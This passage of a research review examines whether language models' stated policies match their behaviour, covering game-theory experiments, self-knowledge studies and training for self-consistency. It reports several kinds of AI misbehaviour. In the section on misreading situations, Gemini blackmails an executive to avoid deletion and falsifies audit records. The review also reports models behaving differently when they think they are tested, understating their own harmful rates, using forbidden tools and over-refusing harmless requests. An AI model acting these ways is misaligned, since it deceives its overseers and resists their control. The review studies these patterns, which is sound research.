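| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, chat version | 66.7% | 52.5% |

GPT-5-mini and the chat version of DeepSeek struggled to apply the rule to a single move, choosing wrongly about a third of the time even when they had identified the player and read a correct history. The other two models applied it well, so part of their trouble in the long match probably came from sustaining it. Even in the long match, rule-following fell only slightly in the early rounds and then levelled off. If every move had carried the same independent chance of error, the number of error-free runs would have kept falling. The errors were probably concentrated in some of the runs, where the model went wrong early.

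### Copying earlier moves

A model that chooses in steps can see its earlier choices and tends to repeat them. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied agents that handle requests one at a time and must not approve restricted ones. After an agent correctly approved a request that looked restricted but whose restriction had been lifted, it became more likely to approve a later request whose restriction still applied. This happened in all 13 open-weight models they tested. The share of sessions without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1% in the worst case, and by less than four percentage points in the three least affected models.

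To test whether the agent was copying its earlier decision, Tian and colleagues changed only the record of that decision, from approving the item to leaving it alone. The agent was then more likely to leave the later item alone too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the original effect, so the agents could follow the restriction when they didn't have to work out whether it applied.

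The violations don't look deliberate. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the models they asked said the restricted item was allowed and then approved it. Yet probes on two of the models could still distinguish the restricted item from an ordinary one after the earlier approval. Copying an earlier approval may therefore be one way a model fails to act on what it knows. In this case the cause is in the conversation, which an experimenter can edit.

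In a repeated trust game, a model that keeps the money once might copy that move in later rounds, even if its partner goes on sending. Copying can also make a model look more consistent, since a model that starts by returning money may carry on doing so. In the marshmallow game of Bogdanov and colleagues, models were about ten times as likely to claim their treat at the first step as at an average later one. Models that had waited once may have kept waiting because they had waited before. But the runs most likely to end early would also have ended at the first step, leaving the more patient ones, so the figures alone can't show that copying was the cause.

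### Misreading the situation

A model can also apply its rule correctly to a situation the experimenter didn't intend. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied Gemini in invented scenarios where it could falsify patient records to pass an audit, look up a secret number it was supposed to guess, or blackmail an executive to avoid deletion. A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and marked the runs in which Gemini clearly recognised the scenario as artificial. Gemini acted unethically almost as often in those runs as it did overall.

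Gemini's interpretation of the scenario made more difference. It behaved better than usual when its reasoning described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and worse when its reasoning treated it as a puzzle or a part to play in a story. In one run, it concluded that blackmail was the "solution" to a classic puzzle. Some of these actions would be acceptable in an actual puzzle or play, so they don't show that Gemini would do the same in a serious situation. But a model that easily mistakes a serious situation for a puzzle could also make that mistake in real use.

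The team stresses that it has shown an association, not a cause. Gemini might choose an action first and then describe the scenario to fit it, much as gpt-oss-20b went on reasoning after its choice had settled. The evidence of a cause is better for Claude. In Anthropic tests cited by the team, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested, and more when researchers altered its internal activity so that it said this less often.

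Models can misread economic games in the same way because the games look like textbook exercises. A model asked how it responds to trust may describe how it treats people, but when given a game with points, it may see an arithmetic problem whose correct answer is to keep the points. GPT-4's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depended heavily on whether the story was a business meeting or a conversation between friends, perhaps partly because the model treated these as different kinds of situation.

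Playing in steps could make a model more or less likely to treat the situation as real. An actual message from another player may look more real than a hypothetical description, but ten identical rounds with numbered payoffs may look even more like a test. An experimenter could show the model the same prompt in a separate session and ask what kind of situation it describes. Asking in the same session might change the model's choice, as questionnaires did in the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues.

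### Which explanations need steps

All of these explanations except copying can produce a gap in a single choice, although a step-by-step interaction may make that gap larger or smaller.

| Explanation | Can it produce a gap in a single choice? | Effect of steps | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned departure | Yes, if the statement can influence somebody | The gap may shrink as statements become more honest | Tell the model that nobody will see its statement |
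| Failure to use what it knows | Yes | More to keep track of and more chances to err | Ask for the prediction or calculation before the choice |
| Copying earlier moves | No | Can start at the second decision | Change only the record of the model's earlier moves |
| Misreading the situation | Yes, if the wording changes the reading | A gap if the steps change the reading | Keep the steps and change the story |

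Failure to use information is the hardest explanation to tell from copying, because both can grow over a long interaction. Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely changes in a model's beliefs after each move followed those that probability theory prescribes. For beliefs that probes read from the model's internal activity, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the two-option games and by the third turn in poker and a word game. A model could therefore play well at first and badly later without copying anything, because it stopped learning properly from new moves.

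Replaying single rounds can help show whether a model's own earlier decisions lead it to depart from its stated policy. Suppose a model says that it always returns the money it is sent, and it plays against a program that always sends money. The model returns the money in 90% of first rounds but only 60% of tenth rounds. The experimenter then gives the model the tenth round in fresh sessions, with a record in which it returned the money in every earlier round. If the rate rises to about 90%, the model's earlier decisions to keep the money probably caused the decline. If the rate stays near 60%, something else did, such as the length of the record. The prompt shouldn't include the total number of rounds, because a selfish player has a good reason to keep the money in a round it knows is the last.

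In the small trust game, the second player has only one decision, so copying can't explain a difference between advance and live answers. Planning can't explain it either if nobody sees the advance answer before the game ends. A failure to apply the rule should affect both answers about equally, since the payoffs and the calculation are the same. If a gap remains after the experimenter has controlled for noise, the order of the options and the expected payoff lost through a careless answer, the most likely explanation is that the model interprets the live question as a different kind of situation.

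## Does a model's description of itself contain knowledge of itself?

A model's description of itself can match its behaviour even if it contains no knowledge specific to that model. Much of the text that models are trained on describes AI assistants, including how they decline harmful requests and agree too readily with users. A model trained on such text can generate the statement "I decline harmful requests", which will usually be true. The statement contains self-specific knowledge only if it fits that model better than it fits AI models in general. This distinction matters most when a model is unusual, because a general description of assistants is then inaccurate.

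### Changing whom the question is about

An experimenter can look for self-specific knowledge by asking a model the same question about itself and about another agent. Suppose a model returns the money in 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of runs in four versions of the trust game. The experimenter describes each version and asks the model in how many of 100 games it would return the money. In fresh sessions, the experimenter gives the same descriptions and asks the model in how many of 100 games a capable AI agent would. If both sets of answers rank the four versions correctly, asking the model about itself did not improve the ranking.

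Blandfort and Pawar, who found almost no correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour, built their study around this control. The twelve model entries were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7 Plus, followed by Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The nine evaluations measured:

- demographic bias in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan;
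- accuracy on knowledge questions;
- abandoning a correct answer under pushback;
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points;
- lying under pressure;
- using a forbidden tool under pressure;
- breaking an airline's rules while serving its customers;
- handing an airline customer over to a human;
- blackmail, leaks and letting someone die in invented company scenarios.

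Each evaluation has several conditions, such as school subjects or types of pressure. The table gives the average correlations between predicted and measured rates across these conditions.

| What the predictor sees | Model asked about itself | Same model asked about AI agents in general | Prediction from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
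| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| Only the other models' measured rates | | | +0.53 (their average) |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. When the exact questions were visible, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance. The other models' answers were more accurate than the model's own, even though each was describing itself. Part of that advantage may come from averaging several answers, which reduces noise.

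Blandfort and Pawar report a result that averaging can't explain. Each model's answers correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27). The researchers also had six models read their own and one another's records and predict the remaining rates. A model predicted its own rates no better than it predicted another model's (+0.24 and +0.25).

Larger models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate. On the four evaluations where the comparison was possible, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for the smaller models. The uncertainty ranges from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with scale remains possible.

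These results are stronger evidence in some evaluations than in others. Nearly all models find the same school subjects hard, so a model could know itself perfectly and still predict its accuracy no better than a general account of models would. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy is specific to a model. For how often models break the airline's rules, the figure is about 97%, so a model had far more to know about itself.

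The researchers also found a small sign of self-specific knowledge. After they accounted for the other models' average behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated with its own behaviour at +0.12 (range +0.05 to +0.20). They warn that this could come from skilful reading of the questions, which might pick up something the other models' average misses.

### The flattering bias

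Naming the model in the question did shift its predictions. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they saw only a description of the evaluation and by 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate harmful behaviour. That prediction was correct, and the largest understatement was 42 points, for using forbidden tools.

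Some of the bias may come from how the question is worded. In a follow-up on the six smaller models, 72% of the answers to "would you" questions were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general. When asked about itself, a model tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", and turn it into a rate of 0%. When asked about AI agents in general, the same model estimated how often assistants fail. A stated rate of 0% is therefore often a rule, and anyone who reads it as a forecast will underestimate how often the model behaves harmfully.

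A model might also know its true rate and hide it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many of them it would do, so it never had to admit to a particular one. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of how often the model would do it. In the four evaluations where they tried this, the estimates had no correlation with behaviour, which suggests that the models weren't simply concealing what they knew. But a model could also give misleading counts, and they don't claim to have ruled that out.

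When models were asked in which of two described situations they would be more likely to act, their answers correlated with their behaviour at +0.22, against +0.04 when they reported a rate directly. Unlike a question about rates, a model can't answer this one with zero. The improvement doesn't show that models have knowledge specific to themselves, because their answers may reflect what they know about assistants in general.

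### Interactions over many steps

The case against self-knowledge is weaker for four of the nine evaluations, those in which behaviour unfolds over many steps. In these, models that were supposed to see the exact test material saw only the start of the interaction, so they may have predicted badly because long interactions are hard to forecast, rather than because they lack self-knowledge. Some of the strongest models also never misbehaved in some of these tests, so there were no differences between conditions to predict.

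On the two airline evaluations, models' answers about themselves were more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general, with correlations of +0.11 against −0.09 for breaking the rules and +0.22 against +0.02 for handing customers over. However, both evaluations come from the same recorded conversations and have only seven conditions each, and a correlation calculated from seven points is typically off by about 0.4. Averaging over models reduces this error, but a difference of 0.2 could still be due to either chance or some self-specific knowledge. The airline tests have the least data and are also among those where models differ most from one another.

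### Passing a self-description to another model

A model's description of itself could also show self-knowledge by leading another model to make the same choices. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) examines whether self-descriptions do this. It compares them to a quine, a computer program that prints its own code, so that running the output gives the program back.

The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, 110 choices between two short options. One choice was whether a headline should use a memorable round figure or the exact one. Each model then wrote descriptions of itself of roughly 100, 500 and 2,000 words, which the researchers put into the system prompts of other models. They scored how closely two sets of choices matched on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same probabilities on every question. A model asked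 twice scored 0.979 against itself, while two different models scored about 0.89 against each other.

Reading a model's self-description didn't bring the other models' choices any closer to that model's. The average match was 0.875 with 500-word descriptions and 0.892 without them. Longer descriptions and paraphrases didn't help, nor did telling the readers to answer as the described model would. The readers changed their choices, but mostly in directions unrelated to the described model's choices, and 15 of 20 pairs ended up further apart.

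Two controls show that the other models could follow text about preferences. When the prompt listed the author's answers to the same 110 questions, the match rose to between 0.955 and 0.960. The researchers also had models follow short policies, one of which favoured caution and deference. Self-descriptions that models wrote while following a policy raised other models' match with the author's new choices by 0.185, nearly as much as the policy text itself (0.198). On the same questions, descriptions written without a policy lowered the match by 0.010. However, a model with a policy in its prompt can restate it without knowing anything about its own habits.

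The failure of ordinary self-descriptions could reflect a lack of self-knowledge, but doesn't prove it. When the researchers gave the other models 50 to 57 answers from the model that wrote the description and tested them on different questions from the same set, the match didn't improve either (0.855, against 0.863 without the answers). If examples of a model's choices don't help to predict the rest, the choices may have no pattern that a description could capture, in which case even a model with an accurate view of itself would have little to write.

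Who wrote the description also made no detectable difference. A model and an outside observer each described the model from the same list of its past choices. The model then scored 0.781 on matching its earlier choices after reading its own description and 0.771 after reading the observer's. Both scores are far below its score after reading a description it had written without a list. The past choices came from questions on which models often changed their answers, which probably made both descriptions misleading.

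Reading its own self-description also moved a model away from its usual choices. The match with those choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918 on average, and to 0.843 for Grok 4.3. The average drop is about two thirds of the gap between two different models. Unrelated prose of similar length lowered the match only to between 0.943 and 0.954, but another model's self-description lowered it to 0.926, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the text describing the model that reads it. As with the questionnaires of Kocielnik and colleagues, if a model describes itself before a behaviour test in the same session, the test measures a model that the description has already changed.

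### Evidence for self-knowledge

The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from models that researchers have fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow set of examples. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and others fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency such as taking risks. The models could then say that they were risk-seeking, although no example had described them that way. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it toxic in general. Models made toxic this way rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and more harmful than models that had been trained back to normal rated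 themselves.

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report numerical preferences as well as broad tendencies. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos that differ in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. Each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. They then used new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate sessions how heavily they weighed each attribute.

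The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them using common sense about condos. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

The researchers also trained the models to report accurately by fine-tuning each one on correct reports for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations increased to 0.74 and 0.75. This introspection training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves. For these, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

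The results for new characters are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because general knowledge can produce both the choices and the reports. A model that associates Jean Valjean with poverty may choose cheap cereal for him and also report a large weight on price. Even the experiment with random weights may show only knowledge of a character. GPT-4o may have learned from the examples that Macbeth likes high ceilings, and used that fact both to choose and to report. Inferring the preference from choices alone would still be impressive, but it wouldn't require the model to examine its own decisions.

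In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict features of its own replies to prompts it hadn't answered, and fine-tuned a second model on the same information to predict the first model's replies. The first model predicted its own replies better, which suggests that it had access to something about itself that the second model lacked.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model's advantage in predicting itself can come from similarity, since a model predicts similar models better than dissimilar ones and is most similar to itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models have this advantage, but attributes it to the concepts a model has learned, not to any explicit awareness of its own processing.

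Later tests of whether models have an advantage in describing themselves have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how each of them would behave, and a model trained on the other's behaviour judged those claims as well as the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. But those explanations concern an answer the model has already given, while a stated policy has to cover choices it hasn't made yet.

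### Whether the report comes from looking inward

Introspection, in a strict sense, means that a model's report comes from examining its own internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for it. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states, not merely use them. The second condition is needed because every answer a model gives uses its internal states.

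They then examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, researchers had recorded a value inside Llama 3.1 8B as it read sentences, sorted the sentences into two groups by that value, and asked the model to sort new ones. The model did better than chance, but simple classifiers that saw only the words did at least as well, so the model could have succeeded without access to its internal states.

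In the other experiment, Lindsey altered Claude models' internal activity to represent a concept and asked whether they noticed an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues repeated it with open-weight models and added cases where they changed only the prompt, telling the model it was obsessed with something. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reported injected thoughts in many of these cases too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't conclude that models can't introspect.

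Their objection to the fine-tuning experiments is milder. A model in the *Looking Inward* experiment could work out its reply internally and then report a feature of it, which meets the first condition but not the second. They say that Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for guessing from the input, but that the reports may come from stored knowledge rather than from observing a decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to describe itself that way.

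In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a common source of choices and reports. They repeated the experiment with the characters on five Qwen3 models. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report its weights accurately without being trained to report. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore learn a consistent policy well before it can describe that policy.

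The researchers then added small sets of trained weights to the early and late versions of the model, 32 of each, to teach them new characters. They measured how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the models that reported accurately (average similarity 0.34) than in those that didn't (0.08). The ranges overlapped, so the measure is better at telling the two groups apart than at identifying a single honest model. It also covers only one simple kind of preference.

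A model's stated policy can be useful without proof of introspection in the strict sense, because a report that comes from stored knowledge is still useful if it is accurate about that model. But the source of the report matters if the model changes later. If the model's choices and reports use the same internal information, changing that information should change both, whereas if the model has memorised the report as a separate fact, further training could change the behaviour without changing the description.

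### How both sets of results can hold

Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate predicting one reply from predicting a rate. A model can predict a feature of its next reply by working out the reply, but it can't work out from a single reply how often it gives way to users across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by training four models to predict features of their own replies, following Binder and colleagues. Accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for a 30B Qwen3 model. But the average correlation between the models' self-reported and measured rates barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19 for Llama and from +0.13 to +0.20 for Qwen.

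A stated policy covers many situations, so it is closer to a rate than to a single reply. Lindsey describes an earlier test by Laine and others, in which models had to predict which of two decision rules they would follow when both fitted the situation. All the models, from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did only slightly better than chance.

That explanation doesn't cover fine-tuned models that can describe a general tendency or a set of weights, since these also apply across many situations. These models may differ in how they acquired the tendency. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights was enough to make it describe a trained behaviour, and that adding a single pattern to its internal activity reproduced the whole effect. Fine-tuning on many examples of one tendency may therefore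 store it in a compact form that can affect both choices and descriptions. An ordinary habit, such as giving way more often in law than in physics, is a by-product of the model's entire training and may not be stored this way.

The experiments also differ in how well general knowledge can predict a model's behaviour. The weights for Macbeth's condo choices were random, so general knowledge could not predict them, and even moderately accurate reports stand out. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, the average behaviour of other models predicts much of what a model does, so a small amount of self-specific knowledge would be hard to detect. Their results rule out a large advantage for self-reports, but not the small one they may have found after accounting for the other models.

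These explanations haven't been tested together on one model. An experimenter could test them with the trust game by fine-tuning one copy of a model on choices in which it returns money to strangers and keeps money from friends, and another copy on the reverse, without describing the rule in the examples. Each copy would then answer the same question about itself and about AI agents in general. If the copies' answers about themselves differed in the direction of their training and their answers about AI agents stayed the same, the copies would have knowledge, specific to themselves, of a rule for a strategic situation.

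If training changed a copy's answers about both itself and AI agents in general, the result would be ambiguous. The training might have changed what the model believes about all AI agents, or the model might be using itself as its example of one. In the second case, the generic question couldn't separate self-knowledge from beliefs about AI agents in general. Comparing each copy's answers with the original model's would at least show how far both had moved. The experimenter could then ask the original model to describe its own habits in the game, before any of this training. If the copies described their new rules accurately but the original couldn't describe its habits, accuracy would depend more on how a model acquires a policy than on its general ability to describe itself.

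## Can statement and behaviour be brought into line?

A developer can close a gap between a model's stated policy and its behaviour by changing either one. If a model claims that it always returns the money in a trust game but does so in 60% of runs, the developer can train it to say "about 60% of the time" or train it to return the money every time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the first goal self-description and the second self-alignment. Both would make the statement accurate, and a first player who knows the true rate can already decide whether to send money. Changing the behaviour gives the first player a better partner, but only if the stated policy is a good one. If a model says it keeps whatever it is sent but sometimes returns money, training it to follow that policy would make it more consistent but a worse partner.

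Either fix can also fail when the presentation changes. For example, a model trained on questions asked in advance might still keep the money when it actually plays the game. Few studies have tested for this.

### A sentence before each round

The easiest fix is to put a statement in the prompt, but results have been mixed. When three models were given their own rankings, two played the trust game more consistently with them. However, *Mind the Gap* found that many models became less consistent when told to follow their own values.

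Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, let the players write the statements. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing and binds nobody. In the version with messages, each player wrote one sentence before every round, read the other player's sentence and then chose A or B. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and each pair played ten rounds of one of four games:

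- the prisoner's dilemma, where B pays more whatever the other player does;
- Snowdrift, where the best reply is the opposite of the other player's choice;
- Stag Hunt, where the best reply is to match it;
- Harmony, where A pays more whatever the other player does.

Each game appeared in six settings, such as business and international relations, so there were 96 comparisons between play with and without messages. On average, players changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. The messages significantly reduced switching in 71 comparisons and increased it in five, all in social or team settings.

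Most of the drop came from Qwen and Granite, which switched more than 90% of the time without messages. A player that chose independently at random in each round would switch at most half the time on average, so these models were alternating between A and B. Lorè and colleagues suggest that they may avoid repeating their last letter, which would have little to do with strategy. Switching fell by only 14.5 points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon.

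Players that switch moves less often don't necessarily do what they say. A player that announces "I will cooperate" before each of the ten rounds and defects every time never switches, while one that keeps its promise to copy the other player's last move may switch often. Lorè and colleagues counted switches but did not score whether choices matched messages. With messages, players chose the cooperative option in the prisoner's dilemma 82% of the time, up from 59% without them. This is consistent with players promising to cooperate and doing so, but it doesn't show how many promises they kept.

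The follow-up experiments give another reason for doubt. The researchers replayed recorded games, changed only the text shown before a choice, and calculated how much each text reduced the expected rate of switching compared with no text. The table gives the reductions in percentage points, so a negative number means more switching.

| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
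|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The player's own message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue" | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |

In the replay, a player's own message reduced switching in Qwen and Falcon less than a remark about the sky did, so the messages don't seem to have worked as commitments. However, the replay misses effects that build up over a game. Granite's switching fell by 73.5 points in full games, and no single message in the replay explains that drop.

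In another follow-up, the effect of a message depended on what the partner had just done. Compared with a cooperative message, a selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points after the partner chose A but lowered it by 24.3 points after the partner chose B. When the researchers removed from Qwen's internal activity a pattern that distinguished cooperative messages from selfish ones, its switching in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 6% to 70%. They didn't try removing a random pattern of the same size, so other disruptions might have had a similar effect.

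Other text in a model's context can also weaken the effect of a statement in the prompt. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), gpt-4.1-mini started with a self-description that called for careful answers. The experimenter replaced it with one that called for decisive answers, let the model build up a memory of interactions, and then restored the original. The answers stayed more decisive than before the swap and matched the restored description poorly. A developer who corrects an agent's stated policy may therefore have to clear its memory too.

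### Training the behaviour on an explicit rule

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to follow utility functions, formulas for how much a player values each result. One version valued only its own expected payoff. The other gave half the weight to that payoff and half to what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy, a way of asking "what if everyone acted as I do?" Only describing these attitudes in the prompt had left GPT-4o highly cooperative and barely responsive to the payoffs.

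The researchers wrote 400 training examples for each version, all of them prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves after seeing the other's move. Each example worked through the calculation and ended with the best plan, assuming that opponents cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment. The trust game and the ultimatum game appeared only in the tests.

In both training and tests, the model gave its choices as a complete plan, a format known as the strategy method. An answer of "1|0|0" in the prisoner's dilemma means that it cooperates if it moves first and defects if it moves second, whatever the first player did. The researchers ran each of 18 games 50 times in fresh conversations, but never asked the model for a move at a point that play had actually reached. The study therefore can't show whether the model would follow its trained plans in step-by-step play.

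The table gives how often each version made a given choice as the second player. The last column shows what a purely selfish player should do.

| Choice | Original GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained to be half moral | Selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Trust game: return the money | 95% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game: accept 15 points when refusing gives 10 | 54% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

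The selfish version always defected as second player in the game it was trained on, as a selfish player should. But the second player in the trust game faces the same choice between a fair payoff and a larger one, and the model still returned the money more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, it refused an offer that any selfish player would accept. It seems to have learned something narrower than maximising its own payoff.

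Its choices also contradicted its stated beliefs. In one prisoner's dilemma, the model estimated a 50% chance that the other player would cooperate if the model cooperated, and a 47% chance if it defected. By these estimates, cooperating as first player would earn 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50, yet the model cooperated in every run. Lu and colleagues think this may come from the training examples, since cooperating was the right first move in many of them.

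They also tested the models outside these games. When asked how willing it would be to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save more lives, the selfish version averaged 20 out of 100 with a family member on board and 87.5 with a colleague. The half-moral version gave 66 and 67. These scores also measure stated preferences rather than behaviour.

The pricing test did involve steps, with two copies of a model setting prices for 300 rounds in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. When the prompt stressed protecting long-term profit, the original GPT-4o charged the most and the half-moral version the least. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the half-moral version often charged slightly less than 1.47. The training therefore had some effect in a step-by-step setting, although each condition had only three runs. The size of the effect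 is also uncertain, because *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by three of the same researchers (Chen, Hansen and Lu), describes the selfish version as settling at the monopoly price, while the original study describes its prices as only moderately above the competitive level.

Lu and colleagues didn't ask the trained models to describe their own rules, and nobody has checked whether GPT-4o's description of its rules changed after this training. In the Kimi experiment, training the model's behaviour also changed the theory it professed.

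### Training the report on the model's own record

A developer can try to correct a model's report by measuring what the model does and training it to say so. But the same weights produce the report and the behaviour, so training one can change the other. In an invented example, a model returns money in 60% of games. Its developer trains it to answer "60%", but the training also raises the rate to 75%, so the answer describes the model as it was before training.

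The developer can measure again and repeat the process. If each round of training moves the behaviour half as far as the round before, the rate goes from 60% to 75%, 82.5% and 86.25%, and settles at 90%. At this fixed point the report matches the behaviour, because training the model to say "90%" no longer changes what it does. But the developer meant to correct the model's description of its behaviour and has changed the behaviour too. If the shifts don't shrink, the report never matches the behaviour.

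Blandfort and Pawar looked for this lag in four models. They showed each model sample questions and trained it to state how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes". After training, all four predicted their own tendency to say yes much better in new categories of question. But Qwen2.5-72B's predictions still fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.85. For Gemma 4 31B, whose behaviour hardly changed, the two figures were almost the same. Blandfort and Pawar call Llama 3.3 70B the clearest case of the lag, but in their table its predictions fit its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74).

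Training can also make a model's reports more accurate by making its behaviour more like that of other models. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's behaviour also rose, by 0.13, so more than half of the gain may come from Llama behaving more like other models. The gains were also narrow, and Llama's and Gemma's reports became less accurate on the sycophancy test.

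The lag isn't inevitable. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) rewarded three small models for correctly predicting, for example, whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. They mostly scored these predictions against each model's behaviour before training, and recalculating the correct answers during training didn't change the results significantly. They trained only a small set of added weights, which may have changed the models' behaviour less than training all the weights would. A developer can check for a lag by measuring the behaviour again after training.

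### Training for agreement

*Self-CTRL*, by Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), is a training method that rewards a model when its stated policy matches its behaviour. The model describes how it handles a kind of request, then responds to one such request in a separate conversation. A judge scores how well the response fits the description, and reinforcement learning makes matching pairs more likely. The researchers can update the descriptions, the responses or both, and they penalise drift in whichever they want to keep fixed.

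The researchers first tried this on a rule with an exact answer. Llama 3.1 8B learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. They never told it the probabilities for half of the coins, then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fitted its own sequences. On ten coins left out of this training, the match between stated and actual probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always stating the average. A model trained on the true probabilities did about as well (0.62).

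In the main test, which concerned refusals, the model stated what it would and would not write for a kind of request, and under which conditions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used each rule to write new requests that the first model should refuse or answer. Before training, Llama refused 36% of the requests it should have refused under its own rules. After training on the descriptions alone, it refused 92% and still answered 99% of those it had said it would answer.

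Training the behaviour instead of the descriptions reduced the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. It also made the model's rules worse guides to borderline cases. When Gemini predicted whether Llama would refuse such requests, it made 29% more errors if it had read Llama's rule than if it hadn't. With training on the descriptions, reading the rule reduced errors by 81%. The researchers attribute this to the untrained rules staying vague, which let Llama follow a rule as it understood it but not as Gemini did. A comparison model rewarded for good responses, without reference to any stated rule, did slightly better on the refusal test than the one trained to follow its rules, so much of the improvement in behaviour may have had little to do with agreement between the rules and the behaviour.

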